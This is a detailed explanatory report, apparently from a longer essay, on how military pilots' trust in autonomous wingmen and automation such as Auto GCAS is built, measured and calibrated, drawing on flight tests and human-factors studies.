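The Air Force presented the loss as a risk worth taking. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees its fighter and advanced aircraft programs, said the response to the crash "validates our approach to accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk", Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* reported. This is a good argument, because an uncrewed prototype can crash in the desert without killing anyone, whereas the same fault in a squadron might have sent a wingman into its lead pilot or grounded a fleet during a war. An air force that waited until it was nearly certain nothing would go wrong would find such faults later and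 more slowly.

But "validates" is too strong. Helfrich said that the program "was and is set up to learn", and on that view it gains whether or not an aircraft crashes, so it is hard to see which result would have counted against the approach. Taking risks in testing lowers the risk in operations only if the tests cover the conditions squadrons will face. The Air Force ordered the aircraft into production in June, about four weeks after flights resumed. As the officer responsible for the program, Helfrich also had an interest in whether the approach was judged a success.

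### How pilots would gain experience

Testing continued during the pause. The Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group the Air Force set up in Nevada to work out how to use CCAs, flew the YFQ-44A from Edwards in early April. Its airmen ran the sorties, rather than engineers or test pilots. Mark Shushnar of Anduril said the aircraft's autonomy had let the unit operate and maintain it "with minimal testing", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*.

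Flights like these are more useful for calibrating trust than a polished demonstration, because ordinary operators do things the designers did not expect and so discover where the software struggles. But the exercise was mostly about deploying and sustaining the aircraft, which gives experience to the people who launch and repair it. The lead pilots who will depend on it in the air have had far less experience with it. The unit's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, said in February that he wanted to take CCAs to major exercises such as Red Flag, the Air Force's large mock air war, "as soon as we can". He expected some of the other pilots to ask why robots were flying with them.

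Frank Kendall, the former Air Force Secretary who rode in the X-62A, argued for this kind of experience at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026. "You have to accumulate a basis for trust over time," he said, and he thought simulations and training exercises were the next step (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). A basis for trust is a better goal than trust itself because it can also help a pilot trust the machine less where it is weak.

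Kendall's two sources of experience, simulators and live flying, have different weaknesses. A simulator can show a pilot fifty jammed radar contacts in an afternoon, including errors she might not meet in years of live flying, but it can only include the faults its builders know about. If a simulator of the YFQ-42A had taken its weight and balance from the same calculation as the autopilot, the two would have matched and the simulated aircraft would have flown normally. Live flying exposes such mistakes, but it uses fuel and range time, and sometimes an aircraft is lost.

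Pilots may not get much live flying with wingmen. In 2025, the Air Force announced that Beale Air Force Base in California was its preferred home for a CCA "Aircraft Readiness Unit", according to The Aviationist's *YFQ-44 CCA Begins Testing with U.S. Air Force Experimental Operations Unit* (2026). The service said the unit would keep aircraft ready to deploy around the world. It added that because the aircraft are semi-autonomous, the unit would not need to fly many sorties each day to stay ready and would need far fewer airmen than a unit with other aircraft.

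Crewed fighters fly in peacetime largely because their pilots need practice. CCA software does not get worse without practice, so keeping the aircraft on the ground would save money and wear. But the lead pilots need practice with CCAs, and fewer sorties give each pilot fewer chances to see one carry out an order incorrectly or fly too close. A pilot might go to war with a wingman she knows mostly from a simulator, and engineers might have changed its software since she last flew with it.

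Pilots could gain a lot from the few live sorties if the Air Force uses most of them for exercises with fighter squadrons and instructors tell pilots what each software update has changed. They will gain little if the sorties are mainly used to check that the aircraft still work.

Both types are due to take part in their first large exercise, Emerald Flag, this month. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, described it as a new kind of opportunity to test how the drones work with crewed aircraft. The Air Force had published no results by December 5, 2026. A spokesperson said it would not comment beforehand on test plans or desired outcomes and would "provide limited details" afterwards, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). There are obvious military reasons for this secrecy,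 but if the Air Force calls the exercise a success, outsiders will have no earlier statement of its aims to compare with the result.

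## How can a pilot's trust be measured?

Nobody can observe a pilot's trust directly, so researchers infer it from her questionnaire answers, her use of the software, and her physical responses. In a questionnaire she can report her trust herself, but she has to interrupt her work to answer or do it afterwards. Behaviour is easy to record in flight, but a pilot may accept a label because she trusts it or because she is too busy to check. Sensors can record her heart rate and eye movements continuously without interrupting her, but many things besides trust affect both.

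### Nine pilots in live flight

DARPA's ACE program used all three. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 jets with cockpit sensors that recorded their physical responses. DARPA wrote that the sensors gave researchers "clues" about whether a pilot trusted the AI.

*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with nine pilots and nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission manager's job while monitoring software that was supposedly flying the jet in a dogfight. In the Iowa flights, the software generated control inputs and a safety pilot in the cockpit carried them out, according to the trade article *Automating Flight Control*. A pilot who let the fight continue may therefore have been trusting the safety pilot as well as the software.

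The researchers recorded three possible signs of trust during flight: whether the pilot disengaged the software, what share of her gaze went to checking it, and her mental workload. They compared these with ordinary trust questionnaires. Earlier studies had mostly analysed questionnaires after the event, and none had measured trust in software during a live dogfight.

All three signs can have other causes. Disengagements are ambiguous for the same reason as ACE's time per disengagement. A pilot may look at the software often because she doubts it, or because the opponent has just got behind her. Workload is the least specific of the three. *An exploration of pilot workload and attention in autonomously piloted fighter aircraft* (Thompson, 2022), a master's thesis from the same university, examined how workload responds to the distance between the aircraft, their relative positions and the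 pilot's other tasks. A pilot's workload could jump during a close pass even if her trust in the software stayed the same.

Highland and colleagues also acknowledge that they had not yet sorted the trust they measured into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust (or distrust). Looking at the software for a tenth of the time might be sensible if it almost never makes mistakes and reckless if it often does, but the eye tracker would record the same tenth in both cases. The same problem affects other studies that use such measures, including *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, in which Smith and Schnell tested an attention-calibration system.

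### Asking the pilot

A widely used questionnaire has 12 statements about trust and distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Researchers usually hand out such questionnaires between trials or at the end of a session. If the software worked well for ten minutes and badly for two, the pilot has to combine both into one set of answers. The questionnaire could therefore fail to detect that a pilot's trust is wrong in both clear and jammed conditions if it is about right on average.

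In *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023) developed the Continuous Online Numerical Score to record changes in trust as they happen. It is a single rating from 1 (no trust) to 5 (total trust) that stays on the screen during the task. One key raises the rating by a point, another lowers it, and a third confirms it. People can change the rating at any time, and a prompt flashes 30 seconds after each report.

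Hartzler's team tried the score with 28 people, 13 of whom had aviation experience. The participants used four or eight simulated drones to find survivors of a tornado in Houston and bring them supplies. The software recommended routes, and every three minutes it switched between good ones and poor ones that might lead through smoke or out of the search area. Nobody told the participants about the switches. In the first three minutes of a mission, the average score was only about a third of a point higher when the recommendations were good (2.98) than when they were poor (2.66).

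Participants could open a recommendation before deciding, or accept or reject a whole set unread. The researchers treated unread acceptance as a sign of high trust, and it was more common when ratings were higher. But the evidence is thin, because participants read 81.1% of the 841 sets before deciding and accepted only 23 unread. Hartzler and colleagues suspect that the workload was too low, which left people plenty of time to check. A lead pilot with twenty seconds to deal with two hostile contacts might accept far more recommendations unread without trusting the software any more than these participants did.

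Giving a score also distracts participants from the task. They often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them aloud. In real combat, a pilot would probably ignore it at the moments when researchers most wanted her answer.

A five-point trust rating also can't be compared directly with the software's reliability. If a pilot gives a 4 to software that is right 90% of the time, nobody can tell whether her rating is too high, because a 4 doesn't mean she expects the software to be right 80% of the time. It would help to ask her how many of the next ten labels she expects to be right in clear conditions, and how many under jamming. One questionnaire that Hartzler's team gave after each mission came closer to this by asking what percentage of the time people expected the system to perform in particular ways.

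### Stated trust and actual use

If questionnaires captured what matters in the cockpit, pilots who reported more trust in automation might be expected to use it more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested this in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* with 17 US Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each completed four computer trials of about five minutes each, monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources at the same time.

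The aviators could hand any of these jobs to automation. The researchers called this delegation if it was unprompted and compliance if it followed an on-screen prompt, which appeared when an aviator's performance dropped. The automation was about 70% reliable in two of the trials and 90% in the other two. The aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology before the trials, and the 12-statement form after each one.

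Aviators who trusted technology more in general also reported more trust after the trials. But neither trust questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they delegated a job or whether they complied with a prompt. The automation's reliability did not predict how much they used it either.

Across 68 trials, the aviators delegated resource management in 59 and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They also followed prompts more often when they reported being busier. A simple explanation for the gap between tracking and communications is that tracking needs constant attention, so handing it over frees more time. A researcher who read delegation as a sign of trust could mistake that gap for far greater trust in the tracking software.

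Leaving the automation on improved the aviators' scores but did not make the work feel easier. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation, which a record of how long it was on could not show.

A study of 17 people can't show that trust and use are unrelated. A simple correlation between general trust and use would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant in a sample that small, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to tell 70% reliability from 90%, or they may have considered both good enough. But *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of the wider literature, also found that the average correlation across people between trusting automation and depending on it was quite low. The gap between stated trust and use is therefore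 probably real, as Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance would suggest. Even if a survey finds that pilots are confident in their wingmen, an air force still knows little about how the pilots will use the aircraft.

### Comparing what pilots did with what they should have done

Researchers learn more from a pilot's behaviour when they know what the pilot should have done. Donnot, Hauret and colleagues took this approach in *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, testing four French military pilots in a Mirage 2000 simulator. Each pilot had to cross hostile territory, bomb a target on time and return without being caught by air defences. Software called PathOptim offered three kinds of route: one that avoided missile batteries as far as possible, one that was as fast as possible, and a compromise between the two.

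During the flight, missile batteries appeared or disappeared, and the pilot had to refresh PathOptim to get updated routes. The researchers also added one threat that PathOptim could not detect, soldiers with rocket launchers. They had told the pilots about the software's limits beforehand.

The researchers coded an event as trust if PathOptim could help and the pilot used it. They coded it as undertrust if PathOptim could help but the pilot did not follow a route, and noted whether he had asked for one. They coded it as overtrust if the pilot consulted PathOptim about the soldiers or failed to refresh it when an update was needed.

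All four pilots bombed the target and survived, and each followed a PathOptim route for 62% to 73% of the flight. But the share of events coded as trust ranged from 33% to 82%, so some pilots were much better than others at relying on the software when it could help.

The percentages are rough because each pilot produced only six to thirteen events, so a single event could move his score by 8 to 17 points. The coding also requires inferring an attitude from an action, and a pilot who forgets to refresh the route while watching an enemy fighter may be overloaded rather than too trusting. PathOptim's codes are therefore better evidence of whether pilots relied on the software appropriately than of how much they trusted it.

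### Reading trust from the body

Bodily signals could in principle track trust from moment to moment without distracting the pilot. Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms*, looked for such a signal in the eye-tracking data from Hartzler's drone experiment. Using data from 22 of the 28 participants, they classed each trust rating as high or low for that person and examined the 30 seconds of gaze before it. Gaze was more scattered before low ratings, as one would expect if people were looking around to check the software.

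The team then trained models to predict the class from the gaze. The best model was 76% accurate. It identified every low-trust case (a recall of 1.00), and 76% of its low-trust labels were correct (a precision of 0.76).

These figures are much less impressive than they look. If 76% of the ratings were low, a program that ignored the eyes and labelled every case as low trust would get the same results, catching every low-trust case and being right 76% of the time. The three figures are consistent only if the model recognised few or no high-trust cases. That would make it useless for detecting overtrust, since a pilot who trusts the software too much will usually be in the high-trust group. Gibbs and colleagues also had to train a separate model for each person, because a model trained across people did not perform well.

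Studies with more sensors have had better results. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* (Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues, 2025), 12 people supervised simulated software that looked for troop movements in satellite data. The researchers recorded brain activity, heartbeat, breathing, sweat, eye movements and behaviour such as how often people reviewed the software's answers. Participants rated their trust every 45 seconds. A model based on these measurements explained about 64% of the variation in ratings from trials not used to build it, and its typical error was 13% of the rating scale.

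However, those unseen trials came from the same 12 people, and the model used about 320 predictors, so it may have learned individual habits that would not help predict anyone else's trust. Kintz, Clark and Anderson ran a harder test by predicting trust in people left out of the training data, and their model still explained 58% of the variation. This suggests that people share some bodily signs of trust, at least within one task.

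It is hard to know which signs of trust to look for. Crowell, Forster and colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory searched about 300 bodily and behavioural variables from soldiers in a combat-vehicle simulator (*Potential Indicators of Team Trust*, 2023). Heart rate, breathing, pupil size and some brain signals correlated with the soldiers' trust in the autonomous systems. But at the usual 5% threshold, about 15 of 300 variables would appear to correlate with trust by chance even if none were related to it, so later experiments need to test these correlations.

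Cockpits also make measurement harder. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, put wristband sensors on people in an F-16 simulator and lost much of the data, partly because the simulator's metal shell interfered with the wireless link. The remaining data showed a small difference in pilots' heart rates around the time they learned whether a decision had been right. But a pilot's heart rate may change because she learns that she has bombed a decoy, regardless of how much she trusts the software that recommended it.

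Ranes and colleagues left bodily signals out of their analysis because they considered them closer to measures of stress than of trust. Even with better sensors, these models could not show whether the software deserved a pilot's trust. They learn to predict people's own ratings, so a perfect model would only predict her questionnaire answers without interrupting her.

### Checking trust against known errors

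A small calculation shows why researchers need to know when the machine was wrong. An operator reviews 200 recommendations from software that is right 180 times:

| | Software right | Software wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator accepts | 171 | 14 | 185 |
| Operator rejects | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

She accepts 14 of the software's 20 wrong recommendations, or 70%, and most of the recommendations she rejects are right. Her review raises the accuracy of the recommendations that go ahead only from 90% to 92.4%. A researcher who knew only that she accepts 92.5% of all recommendations and that the software is 90% reliable might conclude that her trust was well calibrated, because the two figures are close.

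Another operator could also accept 185 recommendations by taking all 180 right ones and five wrong ones. He would catch 15 of the 20 errors, and his acceptance rate would be the same as hers. Researchers therefore need to know which recommendations were wrong to judge whether an operator's trust is calibrated.

Even then, they need to know whether the operator could have done better. If nobody could have spotted the 14 errors in the time available, her accepting them says little about her trust. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, presents a test that takes the person's own ability into account. Taylor worked for SoarTech, a company that measured pilots' trust for ACE. The test compares the software's actual chance of success (P_auto), the pilot's estimate of that chance (P_trust), and her own chance of success if she did the task by hand (P_man). It defines overtrust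 as

P_trust > P_man > P_auto

and undertrust as the reverse:

P_trust < P_man < P_auto

Suppose a pilot can identify 80% of contacts correctly and believes the software identifies 90%. If the software identifies only 70%, she overtrusts it, because she will leave it a job she does better. If it identifies 85%, she should still leave it the job, so the test does not count her overestimate as overtrust. The test therefore catches only mistakes about whether the pilot or the software should do the task. A pilot deciding how many labels to check would still be better off knowing that the figure is 85% and not 90%.

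Applying such a test in flight requires measuring the software as well as the pilot. Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021) reported that SoarTech had measured and modelled pilots' trust in ACE's first phase, and that the next step was to compare that trust with the software's capabilities. SoarTech designed a display that would show the pilot the software's estimated chance of winning in the next 30 seconds. Taylor found that the estimate was hard to calculate and would be useful only if it was reliable.

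Simulators make the comparison easier because the experimenters decide when the software is wrong. In Scielzo and Lin's experiment, 14 military pilots and 14 novices each directed four simulated CCAs against enemy air defences. In each mission, the software scored how likely each of up to five contacts was to be a real target rather than a decoy, and the experimenters made some of the scores misleading. After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

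Participants rated their trust on Hartzler's five-point scale. The average, weighted towards ratings given soon after feedback, was 3.82 in missions where the software started out accurate and 2.37 in missions where it started out inaccurate. When its accuracy changed partway through a mission, the ratings did not change significantly, even though participants were still getting feedback. Without a record of which scores were misleading, the researchers would have had no reason to think the steady ratings were out of date.

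Such comparisons need a fair number of errors. In the 200-recommendation example, the operator accepted 14 of 20 errors, but from so small a sample, her true acceptance rate for errors could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. A pilot whose wingman made one error every fifty flights would need about 1,000 flights to encounter 20 errors. Experimenters can plant errors in a simulator instead, but a pilot who finds that one label in ten is wrong will probably start checking more carefully than she would in the air. She could then look better calibrated in the simulator than she would be with a wingman that is almost always right.

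## How do pilots come to trust or distrust an automated aircraft?

Experiments on pilots' trust usually last a few hours. The best record of how trust changes over years of ordinary flying comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. This software takes control of a fighter shortly before it would hit the ground, flies it clear and gives control back. Auto GCAS is much simpler than a loyal wingman, but pilots depend on it for their lives. Researchers questioned hundreds of them in the years after it entered service.

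Auto GCAS is meant to stop pilots from flying working aircraft into the ground. Such accidents account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024). Some of the pilots are disoriented and think they are flying level when they are upside down in a dive. Others have blacked out in a hard turn. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that a pilot who blacks out is unconscious for 12 seconds on average and needs another 15 to recover. A jet flying at 550 miles per hour covers about four miles in those 27 seconds.

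### When Auto GCAS takes over

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and Lockheed Martin developed the system. According to AFRL, it uses GPS and a digital terrain map to check the jet's projected path for high ground. If a collision is imminent, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times her normal weight.

The hard part is deciding when to do this, and height alone is a poor guide. At 550 miles per hour, a jet that pulls out at a steady 5 g loses about 2,400 feet from a 60-degree dive but less than 100 feet from a 10-degree dive. Popular Science's *AGCAS technology saves pilots' lives* reports that Auto GCAS rescued two pilots who had passed out over Nevada, taking over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in one case and about 4,000 feet in the other.

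The designers therefore measured the danger in units of time. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes flight tests in which pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. Each pilot then rated his anxiety, which showed whether he had pulled up sooner or later than he meant to. The designers used these tests to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider an automatic recovery premature and the last moment when a recovery would still clear the ground.

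Auto GCAS takes over when 1.5 seconds remain in which to start a recovery, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues, 2014). Impact may be several seconds further off. Pilots told the researchers that the software did not act sooner than they would have.

Acting so late leaves little room for error in the map or the prediction. The designers accepted this because they had ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, then not impede the mission, and only then avoid a collision. This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and it can't prevent a crash when it is off. Suppose one version would prevent 98% of crashes and never bother pilots, so they always leave it on. Another would prevent every crash while switched on, but it would interrupt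 so many deliberate low passes that pilots switch it off on a fifth of their dangerous flights. If crashes are equally likely on all of those flights, the second version prevents only 80% of crashes. The real system's designers aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of accident that had happened in the past.

The F-16's older ground-collision system could only give warnings, so it could not save an unconscious pilot. According to the aviation site Fighter Sweep, the warnings usually came late or very low, and the system also gave false orders to pull up. Pilots' irritation with it may be one reason they met Auto GCAS, which had been in development since 1983 or earlier, with "fierce resistance". That phrase comes from Air Force slides in *Distrust of Automation* (2021), published by ASASI, an Australian society of air-safety investigators. A false alarm from Auto GCAS would be more serious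 than one from the older system because it would take control of the jet away from the pilot.

### What the test pilots said

Before Auto GCAS reached the squadrons, Koltai and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown it. Lyons and colleagues appear to have used the same 15 pilots, so the two papers are best read as one study.

The test pilots cared most that the system avoided false alarms, but they also knew that it worked. Air Combat Command reports that in the final tests, completed in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. If the tests were representative, the true failure rate was probably below one in 550 recoveries. That is far better evidence than the 43 flights supporting the autopilot in the YFQ-42A crash. But the tests mainly showed that the system recovers the jet when it should. The Air Force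 needed pilots to fly with it in ordinary training to learn how often it would interrupt them when they were in no danger.

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers of Auto GCAS, and pilots said this had made them more confident in the system before they flew it. They were also more willing to trust a new technology if another pilot presented it, rather than an engineer or a manager. Reputation could also reduce trust. One rumour cited a jet crash as evidence that Auto GCAS didn't work, but that jet did not have the system. Some pilots believed they had flown with Auto GCAS when they had flown with a different system.

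Eleven of the pilots plotted their initial and final trust in the system against how capable they thought it was. On average, they started with too little trust and ended just short of the line where trust equals capability. Koltai and colleagues interpret this as calibration with some healthy scepticism. But the pilots plotted both points from memory and compared their trust with their own opinion of the system, so a pilot who greatly overestimated Auto GCAS could still have marked a point exactly on the line.

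There were already signs that trust might change how pilots fly. Three of the 15 said having Auto GCAS would do so, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. Concern about this led to a dispute over the chevrons, two arrowheads on the pilot's display that move towards each other as a collision approaches and meet when the software takes over. The chevrons let a pilot see a recovery coming and make her own first, but they could also show a daring pilot exactly how much lower she can go. Pilots who tested the system during development mostly wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use mostly wanted them on.

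The 15 pilots had helped develop Auto GCAS, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the pilots too positive about it. Several thought it would be good for other pilots but that they didn't need it themselves.

### What changed in the squadrons

F-16s began receiving Auto GCAS in September 2014. Researchers then followed operational pilots from 2015 to 2018, and *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises the results. The activation rate in the table seems to be the share of pilots who had experienced an automatic recovery.

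| Year of study | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Trust in Auto GCAS | Activation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 168 | Varied widely, "moderate at best" | About 10% |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | Moderate to high | About 20% |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | Very high | About 34% |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and it often confused them. Early errors made them uncertain, and both good and bad stories about the system spread through the squadrons. Some units flew with it off, or turned it off when flying in formation or inspecting another jet for battle damage.

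Stories about saves spread furthest. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Auto GCAS saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. Lyons says an early save strongly boosted trust, and describes the save of a student pilot, captured on video, as the tipping point in the second year. By the third year the video was "kind of legendary".

A video like this is unusually persuasive because the viewer can see what would have happened without the system. The jet is diving close to the ground and the pilot isn't responding. But one save shows only that the system can work, not how often it fails or takes over needlessly, and watching the video again gives a pilot no more evidence.

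Pilots also gained more routine experience. Instructors had them practise with PARS, a related function that flies the recovery at the pilot's request, so the manoeuvre was familiar before they needed it. Auto GCAS became part of the F-16 curriculum. Nuisance recoveries remained the main complaint. Concern about a new kind of nuisance recovery grew in the second year, but by the third a fix was coming and pilots understood when these recoveries would happen and what they could do about them.

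Trust rose partly because the software got better. The researchers passed their findings to the engineers, who improved the system, so some of the pilots' early doubts were justified. The study had no comparison group, and the number of pilots surveyed fell by almost half. Very high trust is also not necessarily calibrated trust. To check calibration, the researchers would have had to ask pilots which dives Auto GCAS would fail to recover from and compare their answers with the engineers' data.

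The official count of saves has the same limits as the video. In November 2025, The Aviationist was still citing the Air Force's 2022 total of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The F-22 saves came in 2016, 2020 and 2021, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022), and disorientation was the most common cause overall. An undated and evidently older count in AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, so one jet presumably had two people aboard. These totals leave out needless recoveries and any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so nobody can calculate a success rate from them. They are still strong evidence that the system is worth having. F-35s have also had it since 2019, and Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that the Navy will begin fitting it to two more types.

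### Performance, process and purpose

Pilots trusted Auto GCAS on all three grounds that Lee and See distinguish. Its saves and test record were evidence of its performance. Pilots learned about its process from the chevrons, the lessons and the engineers' explanations of errors. They had confidence in its purpose because they thought well of the engineers and knew that its designers had put staying out of the pilot's way ahead of preventing every crash.

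The distinction is useful because each kind of trust fails differently. Trust based on performance can mislead a pilot when conditions change. If she has only seen Auto GCAS work over desert, she may trust it too much in a narrow mountain valley, where a small error in its map matters more. Knowing that the system depends on a map gives her a reason to be careful there.

Pilots also lose less trust after an error when they understand why it happened. Lyons reports that technical information about the cause mattered most after the early errors. If engineers can trace a needless recovery to one kind of manoeuvre, pilots have no reason to distrust the system during others.

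Pilots can trust the designers' purpose before the first flight, when they have no other evidence, but this trust is the easiest to misplace because engineers who sincerely want to protect the pilot can still make mistakes. In the second year of the squadron study, the aircraft's performance was the main influence on trust, as one would hope once pilots have real evidence.

### How trust moves within a flight

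*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined how trust changes during a flight, which yearly surveys can't show. The aircraft was a small two-seat aeroplane that could fly with or without a pilot aboard. Ribbit, the Canadian company where most of the researchers worked, had fitted the plane with software that could taxi, take off, cruise and land. Two test pilots and three engineers reviewed videos and data from about 200 hours of testing between 2021 and 2023, and estimated how much they had trusted the software at each point, on a scale from 0 to 1.

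They also estimated a threshold, the amount of trust a pilot needs to leave the software in control. A pilot takes over when the threshold rises above her trust. Suppose her trust stays at 0.7. If she needs 0.4 while cruising and 0.8 just before touchdown, she will take over for the landing even though her trust hasn't changed.

The trust threshold varied more than trust itself. It was very low during taxiing, rose during the take-off run, when the pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software, and was highest on landing. Trust grew slowly during the cruise, where the software always flew more smoothly and precisely than the test pilot. But a sudden dip of the nose just after take-off could cause distrust, even when the dip was objectively safe.

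Pilots sometimes took over for reasons unrelated to safety. The software taxied more gently than a person would, and test pilots with other things to test sometimes lost patience and taxied to the runway themselves. In another kind of test, the aircraft had to rock back and forth so that engineers could measure its stability. Feeling in control mattered to the pilots apart from how well the software flew, and they accepted larger and faster movements when they had the controls, even though they knew the software could make those movements more precisely.

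The evidence for these curves is weak. Nobody recorded trust during the flights. The participants reconstructed it partly from the moments when pilots had disengaged the software, so it is unsurprising that the threshold rises above trust at those moments. The threshold is still useful because it explains why an air force should not assume that a pilot who takes over from a wingman near the ground or the enemy has lost trust in it.

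### An automated pilot that avoids threats by itself

A lead pilot will want her wingman to avoid threats without being told. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, tested how an automated pilot that does this affects the human working with it. In a simulator, 28 non-pilots with an average age of 23 looked for armed enemy ships among fishing and cargo vessels. One automated pilot, Waypoint, flew a fixed search pattern, and the participant had to reroute it around the range of the enemy's weapons. The other, Collision Avoidance, steered around that range by itself.

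Collision Avoidance used a method called a control barrier function. For each enemy ship, let h be the aircraft's safety margin, which is positive outside the range of the ship's weapons and zero at the edge. The software allows only those movements for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here dh/dt is how fast the margin is changing, and α is a function that equals zero when h does. If α(h) is h/50, with h in miles and time in seconds, the margin may shrink by at most 0.1 miles a second when it is five miles, by 0.02 when it is one mile, and not at all when it is zero. The software picks the allowed movement closest to the one that would follow its planned route.

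With few ships, participants took almost no damage with either automated pilot. With many fast ships, they took much less damage with Collision Avoidance than with Waypoint, although missions lasted longer. Their scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, also varied less with Collision Avoidance. The middle half spanned 0.057, compared with 0.163 for Waypoint.

Participants may have lost some situation awareness in exchange. After the missions with many ships, 70.3% of those who had used Waypoint answered a question about the scene correctly, compared with 44.4% of those who had used Collision Avoidance. But the questions seem to have differed. In the examples that Agbeyibor and colleagues give, Waypoint users had to say how many red targets had appeared, while Collision Avoidance users had to say which quarter of the area was emptiest, which may have been harder. Participants looked at the control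 station just as much with both automated pilots.

Collision Avoidance sometimes failed when enemy ships crowded together, because no available movement satisfied the condition for all of them. It gave no warning and flew into range of their weapons. Participants who did not reroute it in time took damage and said afterwards that they trusted it less. Most participants said they would trust the automated pilot with general navigation in real life but would hesitate to let it fly close to enemy ships.

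Agbeyibor and colleagues describe the loss of trust as better calibration. Trust did change in the right direction, but participants drew a slightly wrong lesson. The method was weak where the danger areas of several ships overlapped, but not around a single ship, so someone who distrusted it near every enemy ship would waste effort watching it pass a lone one. Participants could hardly have known this, since the software never reported its failures or their causes. The experiment also didn't measure how far their trust fell, because they filled in the trust questionnaire only once, at the end.

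### From a safety system to a wingman

Pilots' trust in Auto GCAS shows that they will let software take the controls. Most of the 15 test pilots were even comfortable with a computer that does the whole job and tells the human afterwards. But they were judging software with one task. A wingman that chooses how to search an area or which contact to follow lacks nearly everything that made Auto GCAS easy to trust.

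A wingman's success is harder to see. Anyone watching the student's video knows that the jet would have crashed. But if a wingman takes a northern route and comes home safely, the pilot flying with it can't tell whether the southern route would have been safer, or whether there was any danger. She might fly many missions without getting evidence as clear as that video.

The wingman's purpose is also less simple. Auto GCAS is designed to keep the jet from hitting the ground, which is exactly what the pilot needs. A wingman's designers have to balance protecting the lead pilot against completing the mission and preserving the wingman, so the software might be right to leave her without cover for a minute to reach a target. She could be confident that the designers meant well and still not know when it would do this.

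Long before the current aircraft flew, interviewers in the squadron study also asked 131 F-16 pilots and 35 F-22 pilots to name the biggest obstacle to trusting an autonomous wingman. Their main concerns included extra workload, reliability and the lack of a human decision-maker, and some doubted that it could adapt to unfamiliar situations. Pilots in the same interviews spoke well of Auto GCAS. Because the interviewers asked about obstacles, the answers don't show how much pilots would have trusted a wingman overall, but they do show that a good opinion of one system didn't rule out doubts about the other. Similarly, PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes 13 fighter pilots in a simulator whose distrust of one drone did not extend to the rest.

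Pilots may also judge a bad decision differently from a mechanical fault. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* is based on interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who expected to guide a new autonomous teammate much as a parent would. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might not lose trust in it over an unethical act while it was still learning. Once they considered it mature, the same act would probably lower their trust. They would then want to understand how it had reached the decision, but were not sure they could.

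Trust in Auto GCAS carries over best to the parts of a wingman that resemble it, such as a function that keeps the wingman from hitting the lead pilot's jet. That function would still need its own test record. For tactical choices, an air force could copy the methods that built trust in Auto GCAS. It could ask pilots when they want the wingman to interrupt them, as the designers did with the nuisance budget, and tell them the cause of every error. It could also replay a mission in a simulator using the route the wingman rejected, to give pilots a rough idea of how that route would have turned out.

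## What changes when one pilot supervises several aircraft?

The pilots who learned to trust Auto GCAS had one system to judge, and it needed no orders from them. A lead pilot may have to direct several wingmen while flying her own fighter. Each wingman needs orders and occasional checks, and she can think hard about only one at a time. Her trust in one wingman therefore affects the others, because checking it leaves less time for them.

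### Fan-out

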